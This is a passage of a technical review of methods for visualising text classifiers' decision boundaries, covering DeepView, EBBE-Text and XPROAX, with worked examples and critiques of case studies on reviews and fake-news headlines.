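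The remaining term, d_JS, is the Jensen–Shannon metric, which measures how much two sets of probabilities P and Q differ. With M as their average and KL as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, it is

d_JS(P, Q) = √((KL(P‖M) + KL(Q‖M)) / 2)

Schulz and colleagues follow a path between two points instead of comparing only its ends because points with the same prediction may belong to separate regions of a class. If the path crosses another class, the probabilities change along the way and the distance grows. In theory, DeepView uses the shortest path, but it approximates this with a straight line to save time. At λ = 0, the theoretical distance equals the length of the shortest path under the Fisher metric, divided by √8.

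For a linear head with two classes, the classifier's part of the distance between two texts depends only on their scores, because the score changes evenly along the straight line between their embeddings. The table gives example values, calculated with many small steps and a weight vector of length 1. The embeddings differ only at right angles to the boundary in the first three rows, and only parallel to it in the last.

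| Scores of the two reviews | Distance between embeddings | Classifier's part of the distance |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 and −4.0 | 8 | 0.92 |
| 4.0 and 8.0 | 4 | 0.08 |
| 0.2 and −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.07 |
| 4.0 and 4.0 | 5 | 0 |

DeepView thus enlarges the area around the boundary and compresses the areas where the classifier is confident. Two reviews with equal scores have a classifier distance of zero, even if one is about a novel and the other about a kettle. With a linear head and λ = 0, the map therefore arranges texts using only one number for each. Any other differences between the texts must come from the ordinary distance.

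DeepView's inverse projection calculates each background vector as a weighted average of learned vectors, one for each data point, with larger weights for points nearby on the map. With a linear head, the score of each background vector is the same weighted average of the learned vectors' scores, so the background interpolates those scores across the map. A developer could produce the same background without constructing any high-dimensional vectors.

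In the test with 300 photographs, the five nearest neighbours on DeepView's map predicted the network's label with 96.3% accuracy, compared with 18.3% for ordinary UMAP. The map's background matched the network's prediction for 99.5% of the images used to construct the inverse projection, but for only 83.3% of the others. For pictures of clothes, the figures were 98.6% and 95.0%. The background is therefore less reliable between the points, where a drawn boundary usually runs.

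### DeepView for BERT

Schulz and colleagues suggested applying DeepView to text in future work. DeepView needs points between x and y, but there are no such points between two texts. In *Targeted Visualization of the Backbone of Encoder LLMs*, Roberts, Schulz and colleagues (2024) therefore applied it to BERT's text embeddings, taken from the marker token. They used the cosine distance as the ordinary distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors.

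They compared frozen encoders with fine-tuned ones on seven language tasks, including classifying the sentiment of sentences from film reviews and recognising paraphrases. For each dataset they drew a random sample of 250 texts that the classifier had not been trained on. They measured the neighbour error, which is how often the label given by a text's five nearest neighbours on the map differed from the classifier's prediction. The table shows the averages.

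| Encoder | λ = 1 | λ = 0.8 | λ = 0.6 | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 27% | 2% | 2% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| Fine-tuned on one task | 2% | 2% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Fine-tuned on all tasks together | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

With frozen encoders, the predicted classes overlapped on maps made using cosine distance alone (λ = 1), but adding a little information from the classifier separated them. With fine-tuned encoders, the classes were already separate at λ = 1. Roberts and colleagues conclude that a frozen encoder's embeddings contain the information needed for the task but are not organised around it, and that fine-tuning organises them this way.

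That conclusion is reasonable, but the two kinds of classifier also had different heads. The fine-tuned encoders had a single linear layer, while most of the frozen ones had a three-layer head, whose boundary can curve through the representation space. Part of the difference at λ = 1 may come from the shape of the boundary.

The formula also affects how to interpret the sharp fall between λ = 1 and λ = 0.8, because cosine distance can supply far less than 80% of the total at λ = 0.8. Cosine distance shrinks when DeepView adds it up over small steps. For two embeddings of equal length at an angle of 60 degrees, it is 0.5 in one step but 0.055 in ten. If their scores are 4.0 and −4.0, the classifier's part stays at about 0.92. At λ = 0.8, the formula as printed then gives 0.8 × 0.055 = 0.04 from the cosine distance and 0.2 × 0.92 = 0.18 from the classifier, so the classifier supplies about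 four fifths of the distance.

Roberts and colleagues also looked for a manipulated text among 5,000 sentences from film reviews. Someone had added a meaningless web address to a negative sentence to mislead the classifier. The researchers picked the largest uncertain region on the map, started with its most uncertain side and found the sentence at the fifth attempt. This is a single case, and they did not compare the map with a simpler search, such as sorting the sentences by the absolute value of the score, which would also put the uncertain ones first.

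Another of Roberts and colleagues' maps showed that a BERT model trained on all seven tasks represented texts from two of them similarly. Both tasks ask whether one sentence follows from another, and one has far less training data. Roberts and colleagues then fine-tuned an encoder on the larger dataset, froze it and trained a new head on the smaller one. Accuracy on the smaller task rose from 68% to 76%, which is evidence of a connection between the tasks that does not depend on how DeepView drew the map.

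### When the projection uses the predictions

A low neighbour error at λ = 0.8 is partly a result of the method, because DeepView increases the distance between texts with different predictions and the neighbour error measures whether such texts lie apart. The choice of λ adds to this effect, since the researchers selected the maps partly because the classes looked separate. Schulz and colleagues used the largest λ that did not noticeably worsen the neighbour accuracy, and Roberts and colleagues chose 0.8 for frozen encoders on similar grounds.

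If the classifier's head had random weights, its predictions would have nothing to do with whether a review is favourable, but DeepView at λ = 0 would still separate the predicted classes neatly. A classifier that assigned nearly every text to the same class would also have a neighbour error near zero. In the paraphrase task, the frozen classifier's neighbour error was zero at every weight, although its accuracy was only 68%. When averaging, Roberts and colleagues excluded datasets on which a frozen classifier did no better than chance.

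DeepView is still useful despite this objection, because its purpose is to show how the classifier divides the data. Users can colour the points by their true labels and look for texts that lie among those of the other class. They can also see which texts lie together within a class, provided that λ is large enough to preserve differences within classes. But a clear gap on the map is not evidence that the encoder separates the classes, that the predictions are correct or that few texts lie near the boundary.

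The evidence is stronger for the fine-tuned encoders, since their classes were separate at λ = 1, where the projection used no predictions. Fine-tuning had already rearranged the space using the labels of other texts, so the separation of new texts reflects what the encoder learned. It is sensible to compare any DeepView map with its λ = 1 version, and to check a text's neighbours in the full representation space before drawing conclusions from its position.

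### One axis across the classes

A simpler map uses one axis for the difference between the classes and the other for the remaining variation. *Linguistic Firewall* (Alsheich, Peleg and colleagues, 2026) includes such a map for a system that decides which of several AI agents should answer a query. The system turns the query into a vector of 768 numbers and multiplies it by a weight vector for each agent, which gives a score that predicts whether that agent will succeed. The map shows the queries that one agent handled successfully and those it did not.

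Alsheich and colleagues used linear discriminant analysis (LDA) for the horizontal axis. LDA finds the direction in which the two groups differ most relative to the spread within each group. For the vertical axis, they used the first principal component of the query vectors. They chose this combination because t-SNE and UMAP often distort large distances and densities.

LDA has the same circularity problem if its axis is fitted to the texts shown on the map. With 250 texts and 768 coordinates, some direction almost always separates the groups perfectly, even if the labels are random. The axis should therefore be fitted to a different set of texts.

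The agent's true boundary is a flat hyperplane, but the map shows a curve. Alsheich and colleagues trained a second classifier, a support vector machine with a curved boundary, on the two map coordinates and drew its regions as the map's background. They acknowledge that the curvature is an artefact. It arises because the LDA direction depends on the agent's actual successes and failures, and generally differs from the weight vector that determines the decision.

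Using the weight vector itself as the horizontal axis removes the need for a second classifier. Each text then has the horizontal position

x = w · h / ‖w‖

and every point of the boundary has x = −b / ‖w‖, so the boundary is a vertical straight line. With the weights (3, 4) and the bias −5, a text with the embedding (1, 1) lies at x = 1.4 and the boundary at x = 1. The gap of 0.4 is the text's exact distance to the boundary. For the vertical axis, PCA can use what remains of the embeddings after removing their component along w. In BERT-base, this axis shows one of 767 remaining dimensions, so two texts at the same place on the map have the same score but may have little else in common.

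## Drawing the boundary as a straight line with exact distances

EBBE-Text places each text by its distance from a straight boundary, just as a map does when its horizontal axis is the weight vector. The program is designed to put texts that are neighbours in the full representation space at similar heights, but its vertical axis does not correspond to any direction in that space.

### Earlier tools for labelling documents

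Several earlier tools arranged documents around a linear classifier's boundary, mostly to help people train the classifier. In *Visual Classifier Training for Text Document Retrieval*, Heimerl, Koch and colleagues (2012) wanted to help analysts find relevant documents in a large collection. These analysts know their subject but not machine learning. They label some documents, and the classifier learns from them. To save effort, the program uses active learning, suggesting the documents whose labels should help it most. Heimerl and colleagues compared three versions of this process in a user study, two of which had interactive displays of the classifier's current state.

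*FDive* (2019), a paper on a later tool of this kind, describes the earlier system as a support vector machine for text that displays the decision boundary and the documents on it, and lets users choose which to label. The classifier is least certain about documents near the boundary, but Delaforge and colleagues caution that these are not necessarily the most useful ones to label.

*A Visual Approach for Interactive Co-Training* (Han, Zhu and colleagues, 2016) places items along two axes, one for each of two linear support vector machines. The two classifiers use different information about the same item. For a web page, one uses the text on the page and the other uses the text of links that point to it. Each newly labelled page appears as a small square on both axes, in the upper half if that axis's classifier classifies it as relevant and in the lower half if not. The program divides each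 axis into intervals and stacks the squares in each. A square's colour shows how the page's nearest neighbours are labelled, so a square in the lower half with the colour for "relevant" may be a mistake.

The position on each axis is a calibrated confidence, not a distance. Han and colleagues calibrated the scores because they needed to compare two classifiers, whose raw scores can have different scales. They note that the earlier tool ModelTracker has a similar display for a single classifier.

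Other researchers have visualised support vector machines to show which features matter. *Open-Box Training of Kernel Support Vector Machines* (Khatami and Schultz, 2019) mentions moving projections, which help users find the variables the classifier relies on most, and nomograms, which chart how each feature's value changes the probability of a class. These displays are useful when the features have names, but the coordinates of a text embedding have none, so EBBE-Text explains a text's position through other texts.

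### From texts to a graph of neighbours

EBBE-Text starts with a trained classifier and a collection of texts. The encoder turns each text into an embedding, and the program calculates its boundary point with the formula discussed earlier (the printed version omits the bias). For 10,000 texts, this gives 20,000 points, half of them boundary points.

The program then uses the first stage of UMAP to link each point to its nearest neighbours, four by default. The link to the nearest neighbour has a weight of 1, and the others have lower weights. UMAP treats these weights as probabilities that two points are neighbours. If the weight is 0.5 in one direction and 0.4 in the other, UMAP's usual rule combines them into 0.5 + 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7.

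EBBE-Text draws the boundary using only this graph, not UMAP's flat map, so it avoids the errors caused by reducing the embeddings to two dimensions. But it keeps UMAP's local scaling, so a link shows that two texts are neighbours but not how similar they are.

Whether a text links to the boundary depends on how its distance from the boundary compares with its distance from other texts. If some reviews lie 4 from the boundary and about 0.5 from one another, the four nearest neighbours of each review are other reviews. The boundary points also mostly link to each other, because two boundary points are never farther apart than the texts they belong to. If the reviews were only 0.2 from the boundary, each would probably link to its own boundary point. This explains why Delaforge and colleagues observed few links between the texts and the boundary when a network is very confident.

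### Cutting the graph into localities

With four neighbours per point, the graph usually consists of one connected component or a few large ones. The program limits each component to 800 points and 3,200 links. If a component exceeds either limit, the program deletes its links one by one, weakest first, until the pieces are small enough. A graph of 20,000 points therefore breaks into at least 25 pieces.

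Some of these pieces contain few or no boundary points, so the program cannot place their texts properly around the boundary. It therefore requires each piece to have a minimum number of boundary points, which depends on the binary logarithm of the number of texts in the piece. If the minimum equals this logarithm, a piece with 16 texts needs four boundary points and one with 256 texts needs eight.

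The program starts with the piece that has the fewest texts. If this piece has too few boundary points, the program finds the texts in it whose boundary points are in other pieces. It takes the one closest to the boundary and links it to its boundary point with a weight of 1, which merges the two pieces. It then repeats the process with the smallest remaining piece. Delaforge and colleagues chose the logarithm because it grows slowly, so the program adds few links and changes UMAP's graph as little as possible.

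Merging can create pieces that exceed the limits. To split them, the program calculates each link's betweenness, which measures how many shortest paths between points run along it. If a single link joins two groups of ten texts, all 100 shortest paths from one group to the other use it. The program deletes the link with the highest betweenness, recalculates the values and repeats. Delaforge and colleagues explain that a few pairs of similar texts sometimes join two groups that otherwise differ greatly in vocabulary or structure.

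The program does not delete links with a weight of 1 at this stage, so no text loses its nearest neighbour. Splitting can again leave a piece with too few boundary points, so merging and splitting alternate until every piece meets all the requirements. A piece held together only by links with a weight of 1 cannot be split, so the program may fail on some collections.

The pieces that remain are the localities. Two steps complete their graphs:

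- The program links each text to its own boundary point if both are in the same locality.
- It keeps the boundary points that have a link to a text, along with those on the shortest paths between them, and deletes the rest.

The localities depend on these settings as well as on the classifier. Lower limits produce smaller, more specific localities. The program may also separate two similar reviews by deleting the link between them, so a text may have a close neighbour in the other class even if its locality contains no opposite predictions.

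Localities can be much smaller than the limits allow. The fake-news case has 8,972 headlines, and its locality numbers reach 650. If the numbering is consecutive, the average locality contains fewer than 14 headlines.

### Ordering the boundary points along a line

The boundary of a linear head on BERT-base has 767 dimensions, but the drawing reduces it to a vertical line. The program therefore has to put the boundary points of each locality in a single order. To keep linked points close together, it minimises the sum of the distances between their places in the order.

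Suppose four boundary points p, q, r and s form a chain, with links from p to q, q to r and r to s. In the order p, q, r, s, each link spans one place, so the sum is 3. In the order p, r, q, s, the links span two, one and two places, so the sum is 5. The first order is better, but its reverse, s, r, q, p, is equally good, so the choice of which end of the line goes at the top is arbitrary.

Finding the best order is an NP-complete problem, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Twenty points have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders. EBBE-Text uses an approximate method that starts from a rough order and improves it by swapping points. At each step, it picks a point at random and searches for the swap that reduces the sum most. It searches all other points in 10% of the steps, and in the rest only those within two places of the median position of the chosen point's neighbours. It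 stops when the sum no longer improves significantly. Because the choices are random, two runs can produce different orders for the same classifier.

The boundary points of a locality often form several groups that have no direct links to each other. The program orders each group separately and stacks the groups on top of one another, beginning with the largest. To choose the next group, it compares each end u of the existing stack with each end w of the groups still to be placed:

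px(u, w) = Σ 1 / SP(v, u)² + Σ 1 / SP(v′, w)²

SP is the length of the shortest path between two points in the locality's graph, and this path may pass through texts. The first sum runs over the points v in the group that contains w, and the second over the points v′ in the group that contains u. The program joins the pair of ends with the highest value and reverses the new group if necessary.

This formula favours large groups. In the first sum, a group of two points, one two links away and the other three, contributes 1/4 + 1/9 = 0.36. A group of ten points, all four links away, contributes 10/16 = 0.63. The larger group may therefore be placed next even though all its points are farther away, so groups adjacent on the drawn line are not necessarily the closest in the representation space.

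### Placing the texts

Once the boundary points are in order, the program places the texts, starting with those nearest the boundary. A text's horizontal position is its distance from the boundary, to the left or right according to the predicted class. Its vertical position is the median height of its neighbours that have already been placed. If there are none, the program skips the text and returns to it later.

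Suppose four boundary points are at heights 1 to 4. Text A is linked to points 1 and 3, and text B is linked to A and point 4. If A is nearer the boundary than B, the program places A first.

| Text | Neighbours already placed | Their heights | Height of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Points 1 and 3 | 1, 3 | 2 |
| B | Text A and point 4 | 2, 4 | 3 |

Text A is now level with boundary point 2, although it has no link to that point and may be far from it. Points 1 and 2 are as far apart in the drawing as points 2 and 3, even if the true distances are 0.1 and 10. Reversing the order of the boundary points would be equally valid and would put A at height 3 and B at height 2.

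A text's height also depends on which texts are nearer the boundary. If B were nearer than A, the program would place B first. The only neighbour of B already placed would be point 4, so B would go to height 4. A would then have neighbours at heights 1, 3 and 4, and would go to height 3. Both texts would be one higher than before, although the links would be the same.

Height therefore has no unit, and a vertical gap cannot be converted into a distance between embeddings. If the horizontal axis shows true distances, two texts that are 3 apart horizontally are at least 3 apart in the representation space, because the horizontal gap is one component of the distance between them. The drawing does not show how much farther apart they may be, so users who want to find a text's neighbours should follow the links.

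### A vertical axis with a unit

A linear projection can give the second axis a defined meaning. Jorgensen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Visualizations of Data Spaces for Classification Problems*, propose a method called principal covariates classification, which they apply to chemical data. It looks for a projection T = XP that minimises

ℓ = α ‖X − XPPᵀ‖² + (1 − α) ‖Z − TQ‖²

X contains the data, Z the classifier's scores, and Q the weights that reconstruct the scores from the map. The first term measures how much of the data the map loses, and the second measures how badly the map reproduces the scores. With α = 1, the method is PCA. As α approaches 0, a map for a linear classifier with two classes can reproduce the scores completely. Jorgensen and colleagues recommend a small value such as 0.05, which captures the boundary well and leaves a second direction to show other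 variation in the data.

They tested the method on 7,660 molecules, some of which are toxic to nerves. On a PCA map the toxic and non-toxic molecules were hard to tell apart, and a classifier trained on the map's coordinates labelled every molecule non-toxic. Lowering α made the separation clearer and the predictions from the map more accurate. The vertical axis showed how the molecules differ in ways that do not influence the classification.

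For texts, such an axis would be a fixed combination of the embedding's coordinates. Equal vertical gaps would represent equal shifts along one direction, and a new text would have a definite height. But two dimensions cannot preserve all the neighbours. Jorgensen and colleagues used eight components instead of two to search for the closest pairs of toxic and non-toxic molecules. EBBE-Text has no fixed unit of distance, but it draws links between neighbours found in the full space.

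### What the horizontal axis measures

The horizontal axis cannot show the network's output probability, although Delaforge and colleagues also describe it that way. In the fake-news case, the plotted values range from about −2 in one locality to −12 in others, but a probability lies between 0 and 1.

The values fit the raw score best. Uncertainty appears to mean the probability of the class that the network did not predict. In the locality that reaches about −2, most headlines have an uncertainty close to 0.1, and a score of −2 corresponds to an uncertainty of 0.12. The table shows the same conversion for other values in the case study.

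| Plotted value | Uncertainty if the value is the score |
|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 |
| −4 | 0.018 |
| −6 | 0.0025 |
| −12 | 0.000006 |

True distances would also fit if the weight vector's length were about 1, since the score is the distance multiplied by that length. Within one model, the difference between score and distance hardly matters to a viewer, because the proportions between the distances and the heights of the texts stay the same.

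The scale of the horizontal axis matters when a user compares it with distances between embeddings. If the weight vector has a length of 5 and the axis shows scores, texts that appear 3 apart may be only 0.6 apart in the representation space. The plotted distances are then exact only up to a constant factor. Dividing the plotted values by the length of the weight vector would remove the ambiguity.

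### The overview

EBBE-Text opens with an overview that shows every locality as a small streamgraph, a smooth filled curve showing how many texts lie at each distance from the boundary. The boundary is a grey line, and the side a text falls on shows its predicted label. Colour shows the true label. In the Amazon data, negative reviews are orange and positive ones are green, and the classifier predicts "negative" to the left of the line, so green on the left shows positive reviews that the classifier got wrong.

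The streamgraphs fill a grid with seven columns. At first, localities dominated by one class are on the left, those dominated by the other are on the right, and the largest in each column are at the top. With 650 localities the grid has 93 rows, so users can also sort it by the number of misclassified texts or by how evenly the texts are spread over the two sides of the boundary.

Another option is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how well the predictions agree with the labels. It is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for random guessing:

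MCC = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and TN are the numbers of correctly classified positive and negative texts. FP is the number of negative texts classified as positive, and FN is the number of positive texts classified as negative. Suppose a locality has 90 positive and 10 negative reviews, and the classifier gets 85 of the positive ones and 2 of the negative ones right. Its accuracy is 87%, but its coefficient is only 0.17 because it misclassifies most of the negative reviews. This makes the coefficient a better measure than accuracy for localities where one class dominates. If all the texts in a locality have the same label, the denominator is zero and the coefficient is undefined, so it is better to sort such localities by number of errors.

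Users can also sort by the Shapiro–Wilk test, which needs no labels and checks whether the distances in a locality follow a normal distribution. Delaforge and colleagues suggest that a normal distribution may mean that the network fails to separate the texts or that the texts are ambiguous. This holds only if the distribution is centred near the boundary, because distances in a locality far from the boundary can also be normally distributed when every text is classified confidently and correctly.

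### The locality view

Clicking on a streamgraph opens the locality view, which shows the boundary drawing on the left. When a user selects a text, black links connect it to its direct neighbours, and blue links show paths to the boundary through chains of neighbouring texts. A link on a path turns pink if it crosses the boundary, meaning that it joins two neighbours with different predictions.

The middle of the screen shows the selected text, its neighbours and the texts on the paths, arranged as a tree. A small symbol beside each text gives its true label, the predicted class and the uncertainty. It also shows how many neighbours are nearer the boundary and how many are farther from it. For uncertainties, ".4" means about 0.4 and "−4" means about 10⁻⁴. If the network uses attention, the user can colour the words by their attention weights.

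The right side shows the ten most relevant words in the locality, leaving out common words such as "the". The relevance of a word w in a locality l is

r(w, l) = λ log p(w, l) + (1 − λ) log (p(w, l) / p(w))

Here p(w, l) is the word's frequency in the locality and p(w) is its frequency in the whole collection. Suppose that "book" makes up 3% of the words in a locality and 2% of those in the collection, while "condition" makes up 1% and 0.1%. With λ = 1, only the frequency in the locality counts, so "book" ranks higher. With λ = 0.5, "condition" scores −1.15 and "book" scores −1.55, so "condition" ranks higher because it is ten times as common in the locality as in the whole collection.

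Bars beside each word show how the texts containing it are distributed across true or predicted classes, both in this locality and in the whole collection. A chi-squared test gives a p-value for the difference, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if the texts in the locality followed the same distribution as the rest. Delaforge and colleagues misinterpret it as the probability that the network behaves the same way in the locality as in the whole collection.

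A low p-value may also have little to do with the word. If nearly all texts in a locality have the same prediction, almost any word in them will appear to be treated differently there. With 650 localities and ten words in each, about 325 of the 6,500 tests would fall below 0.05 even if no differences existed. The p-values are useful for finding words to examine, but they do not show that a word influenced a prediction.

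Users can replace the word list with PCA, t-SNE and UMAP maps of the texts, which have Voronoi cells coloured by predicted class. Selecting a text marks it on these maps too and draws its links, so users can see where a map has separated close neighbours.

A form lets users enter their own text, or edit one from the collection, and classify it. The result appears in the boundary drawing as a yellow line instead of a dot. Delaforge and colleagues chose a line because it makes comparison with the other texts easier. A dot would also need a height, which the new text lacks because it is not part of the graph.

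### Running times and technical limits

Delaforge and colleagues timed each step for 10,000 texts on a computer with 40 processor cores. They used three networks: a recurrent network with attention, a version of GPT-2, and a recurrent network that also reconstructs its input.

| Step | Recurrent with attention (50 coordinates) | GPT-2 (1,024 coordinates) | Recurrent with reconstruction (1,024 coordinates) |
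|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating boundary points | up to 5 s | up to 5 s | up to 5 s |
| Building the graph | 15 s | 12 s | 21 s |
| First cut | 31 min | 17 min | 11 min |
| Merging and splitting | 3 min | 2 min | 17 s |
| Final links | 6 s | 6 s | 9 s |
| Deleting unneeded boundary points | 12 min | 25 s | up to 5 s |
| Ordering boundary points | 54 min | 150 min | 195 min |
| Placing texts | 4 min | 5 min | 52 min |
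| Approximate total | 1.7 h | 2.9 h | 4.3 h |

Ordering the boundary points took the most time with every network. Delaforge and colleagues conclude that the size of the embeddings has little effect on the running time. This makes sense because most of the steps after building the graph use its links instead of the vectors. The steps that use the full vectors most heavily took less than half a minute.

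Using three neighbours per point instead of four reduces the running time. Delaforge and colleagues advise against using EBBE-Text for more than 100,000 texts. The tool does the calculation before the user explores the drawing, but has to repeat it whenever the network is retrained, because retraining changes both the embeddings and the boundary. It is therefore poorly suited to the repeated labelling and retraining that the earlier tools were built for. It also has no function for correcting labels.

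Drawing the boundary as a straight line requires two classes and a linear last layer. The linear layer is an easy condition to meet because the program treats everything before the last layer as the encoder, so a network with a three-layer head qualifies if the last of those layers is linear. The method does not work for a classifier whose boundary in the embedding space is curved, such as a support vector machine with a radial basis function kernel.

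Delaforge and colleagues expect that an extension to more than two classes would have to either compare one class with all the others or lose information about how similar texts are. With a softmax head, the boundary between one class and all the others usually has several flat pieces, so a single hyperplane would not give the correct distances. Comparing two classes at a time would keep each boundary flat, but ten classes would need 45 drawings.

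The placement rule can also make points overlap when a very confident network is drawn. For example, if ten reviews have text A as their only neighbour with a position in the drawing, the rule puts all ten at A's height, and those with similar scores cover one another.

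## Comparing similar texts on either side of the boundary

To understand why a review falls on one side of the boundary, a user can compare it with real reviews whose embeddings lie nearby. EBBE-Text also shows chains of neighbours that lead from the review to the boundary. Other methods generate new texts instead.

The real neighbours are texts that people wrote, so they show how the classifier treats ordinary writing. But two real reviews usually differ in many words at once, so comparing them cannot, on its own, show which difference matters.

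A chain divides the path to the boundary into smaller steps. Suppose its reviews score 3.1, 1.8, 0.6 and −0.9. The last two have different predictions, so they are the pair to compare, although they may still differ in length, product and tone. The steps can also vary greatly in size.

A generated text can differ from the original in a single word, which makes it easier to find the cause of a changed prediction. However, the generated text may be unlike anything the classifier would normally receive.

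### Three reviews of a book delivery

Delaforge and colleagues tried EBBE-Text on three networks. One, a recurrent network, classified Amazon reviews and also learned to reconstruct them. They examined 50,000 reviews, including some from the training data, and chose a locality where the predictions were slightly better than in the whole collection (a Matthews coefficient of 0.75 compared with 0.71).

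There they found three favourable reviews of books that had arrived quickly and compared the wording.

| Arrival | Condition |
|---|---|
| "in a short amount of time" | "great condition" |
| "after just a few days" | "great condition" |
| "within a few days" | "the condition that was listed" |

The network classified all three texts correctly, with uncertainties of about 0.01 or less, but they lay at different distances from the boundary. Delaforge and colleagues judge that "a short time" sounds better than "a few days", and "great condition" better than "the listed condition". They conclude that the network detected these nuances.

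Distances are useful here because the three probabilities are all close to 1.

The comparison does not show which phrase caused which difference, because the last review differs from the first in both phrases, in word order and in the added words "I received the book". A user could separate the effects of the phrases by entering all four combinations, in otherwise identical sentences, into EBBE-Text's input form. The scores in the table are invented.

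| | "great condition" | "the condition that was listed" |
|---|---|---|
| "in a short amount of time" | 6.5 | 5.0 |
| "within a few days" | 6.1 | 4.6 |

With these scores, the slower delivery lowers the score by 0.4 and the weaker praise lowers it by 1.5, regardless of the other phrase. If the bottom right score were 3.0 instead, the effect of each phrase would depend on the other. The real reviews fill only three of the four cells, and their surrounding words differ. The network may also have been trained on some of these reviews, with their labels.

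### A book that never arrived

Delaforge and colleagues examined another network, a recurrent one with attention that was trained only to classify. From 100,000 Amazon reviews, they selected one that was labelled positive but that the network classified as negative. TheText reads as a complaint, so the label is probably wrong. They noticed similar labelling errors in several other localities.

Delaforge and colleagues then looked at another review, the one nearest the boundary among the texts on the selected review's paths. It sounds favourable until the end, where the customer reports that the product never arrived. The network classified it as negative, with high attention weights on the part about the missing delivery. When they deleted that part and entered the remaining text, the prediction changed to positive.

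This deletion is the best evidence in the case studies about what influences a prediction, because it changes only one part of the text. But it concerns only the neighbouring review and does not explain why the network classified the mislabelled review as negative.

Deleting the ending also shortened the review, which could have affected the score. A user could check this by deleting a passage of the same length from elsewhere in the review, or by replacing the complaint with a statement that the book arrived on time. Repeating both tests on every review that mentions a missing delivery would show whether the network follows a general rule.

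Such rules may not hold everywhere. In the same locality, the network classified reviews containing the word "disappointed" as negative, but Delaforge and colleagues found another locality where it treated the word very differently. Phrases such as "not disappointed" could explain the difference.

### Should the boundary between fake and real news move?

The last network was a version of GPT-2 that classified news titles as fake or real. Delaforge and colleagues examined 8,972 titles from the test set. The network misclassified 702 real titles as fake but only 2 fake titles as real, an overall error rate of 7.8%.

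All the titles in locality 200 were real, but the network classified almost half of them as fake. Delaforge and colleagues could not tell why from the titles. However, the predictions were uncertain, and no title in this locality was more than 2 from the boundary on the fake side. In three localities without errors, the titles on that side were at least 12 from the boundary.

Across the overview, too, localities with errors stayed within 4 of the boundary, while those without errors rarely contained a title closer than 6. Delaforge and colleagues conclude that training should move the boundary towards the fake side.

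The simplest way to do this is to change only the bias. Let s be the score for "real", and assume that the plotted values are scores, which fits them best. Adding δ to the bias raises every score by δ, so the network calls a title fake only if its original score was below −δ. The number of errors becomes

E(δ) = 704 − R(δ) + F(δ)

R(δ) is the number of real titles with original scores between −δ and 0, which the change corrects. F(δ) is the number of fake titles in the same range, which become new errors.

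In locality 200, a shift slightly above 2 would correct every error without introducing new ones, because the locality contains no fake titles. A shift of 5 falls between the distances of 4 and 6, so it should correct nearly all 702 errors in the test set, but F(5) is unknown. The limit of 4 applies to all titles in the localities with errors, so a shift of 5 would also reclassify as real any fake titles there that the network had classified correctly.

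Delaforge and colleagues do not report how many fake titles lie in the strip. If it contains all 702 misclassified real titles and 100 fake ones, classifying everything in it as real reduces the errors from 704 to 102. With 900 fake titles, the errors rise to 902. If missing a fake title is ten times as harmful as flagging a real one, even the first outcome is worse than the present boundary, with a weighted error total of 1,020 instead of 722.

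Changing the bias cannot separate titles that are in the wrong order. The table shows five invented titles.

| Title | Original score | δ = 0 | δ = 1.5 | δ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake A | −8.0 | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Real B | −3.5 | Wrong | Wrong | Correct |
| Fake C | −2.0 | Correct | Correct | Wrong |
| Real D | −1.0 | Wrong | Correct | Correct |
| Real E | 3.0 | Correct | Correct | Correct |

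Real B has a lower score than Fake C, so no value of δ classifies both correctly. Retraining could reverse their order, because it changes the weights and usually the embeddings too. But it also changes every distance in the drawing, so the gap between 4 and 6 does not show where the new boundary should be.

Delaforge and colleagues suggest that the network may need more training or that the test set may be unrepresentative. Their drawing of the test titles cannot distinguish between these explanations, but the training titles could help. If the head has a bias, the slope of the training loss with respect to it is proportional to

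Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)

where pᵢ is the predicted probability that title i is real and yᵢ is 1 for real titles and 0 for fake ones. At the minimum of the loss this sum is zero, so the average predicted probability equals the share of real titles in the training set. On the test set, the network predicted "real" 700 times too few. If it also does so on the training titles, more training may help. If it does not, the cause is more likely to be overfitting or a difference between the two sets.

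A difference in the proportion of real titles would hardly justify a shift of 5 by itself. For a calibrated classifier, the appropriate shift is the logarithm of the factor by which the odds change, so a shift of 5 would require the odds of a title being real to rise by a factor of e⁵, or about 148. If half of the training titles were real, 99.3% of the new ones would have to be. Whatever the reason for a shift, its size should be chosen on titles outside the test set, because choosing the best δ for these 8,972 titles would make their measured error rate too low.

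### How XPROAX searches for texts near the boundary

None of the three case studies required the program to generate texts. *XPROAX* (Cai, Zimek and Ntoutsi, 2021) generates texts to explain a single prediction. The method needs only the classifier's probabilities, not its embeddings or weights.

It uses a separate autoencoder, whose encoder turns a text into a vector of 128 numbers and whose decoder turns such a vector back into words. The autoencoder learns to restore randomly damaged texts, which encourages it to give similar texts similar vectors. Its vector space is different from the classifier's representation space, so distances in one are not distances in the other, and the classifier's boundary is generally curved in the autoencoder's space.

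To explain the prediction for a text x, the method proceeds as follows:

1. Encode x and a collection of 20,000 real texts. Among the texts that the classifier puts in the other class, choose the 25 closest to x as landmarks.
2. Draw two landmarks at random and take evenly spaced points on the line between them.
3. Decode each point into a text and classify it. Keep the points whose texts are in the opposite class to x.
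4. Take evenly spaced points on the line from each of these to x, and decode and classify them too. The closest one in the opposite class becomes a new landmark.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are 25 new landmarks, which replace the old ones.
6. Start another round with the new landmarks. Stop when successive rounds find nothing closer or reach a fixed limit.

With ten intervals per line, one round can generate up to 3,300 texts. The printed formula for the points on a line subtracts the two vectors in the wrong order, so the points would move away from the second vector instead of towards it, but the description makes clear that they should lie between the two.

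A two-dimensional example shows why the method first moves between landmarks. Suppose x is at (1, 1), the landmarks are at (5, 1) and (1, 5), and the boundary is the line u + v = 4. Moving straight from either landmark to x crosses the boundary 2 units from x. The midpoint between the landmarks is (3, 3), and moving from there to x crosses the boundary at (2, 2), only 1.41 units away. (The example uses straight-line distances, whereas XPROAX uses cosine distance.)

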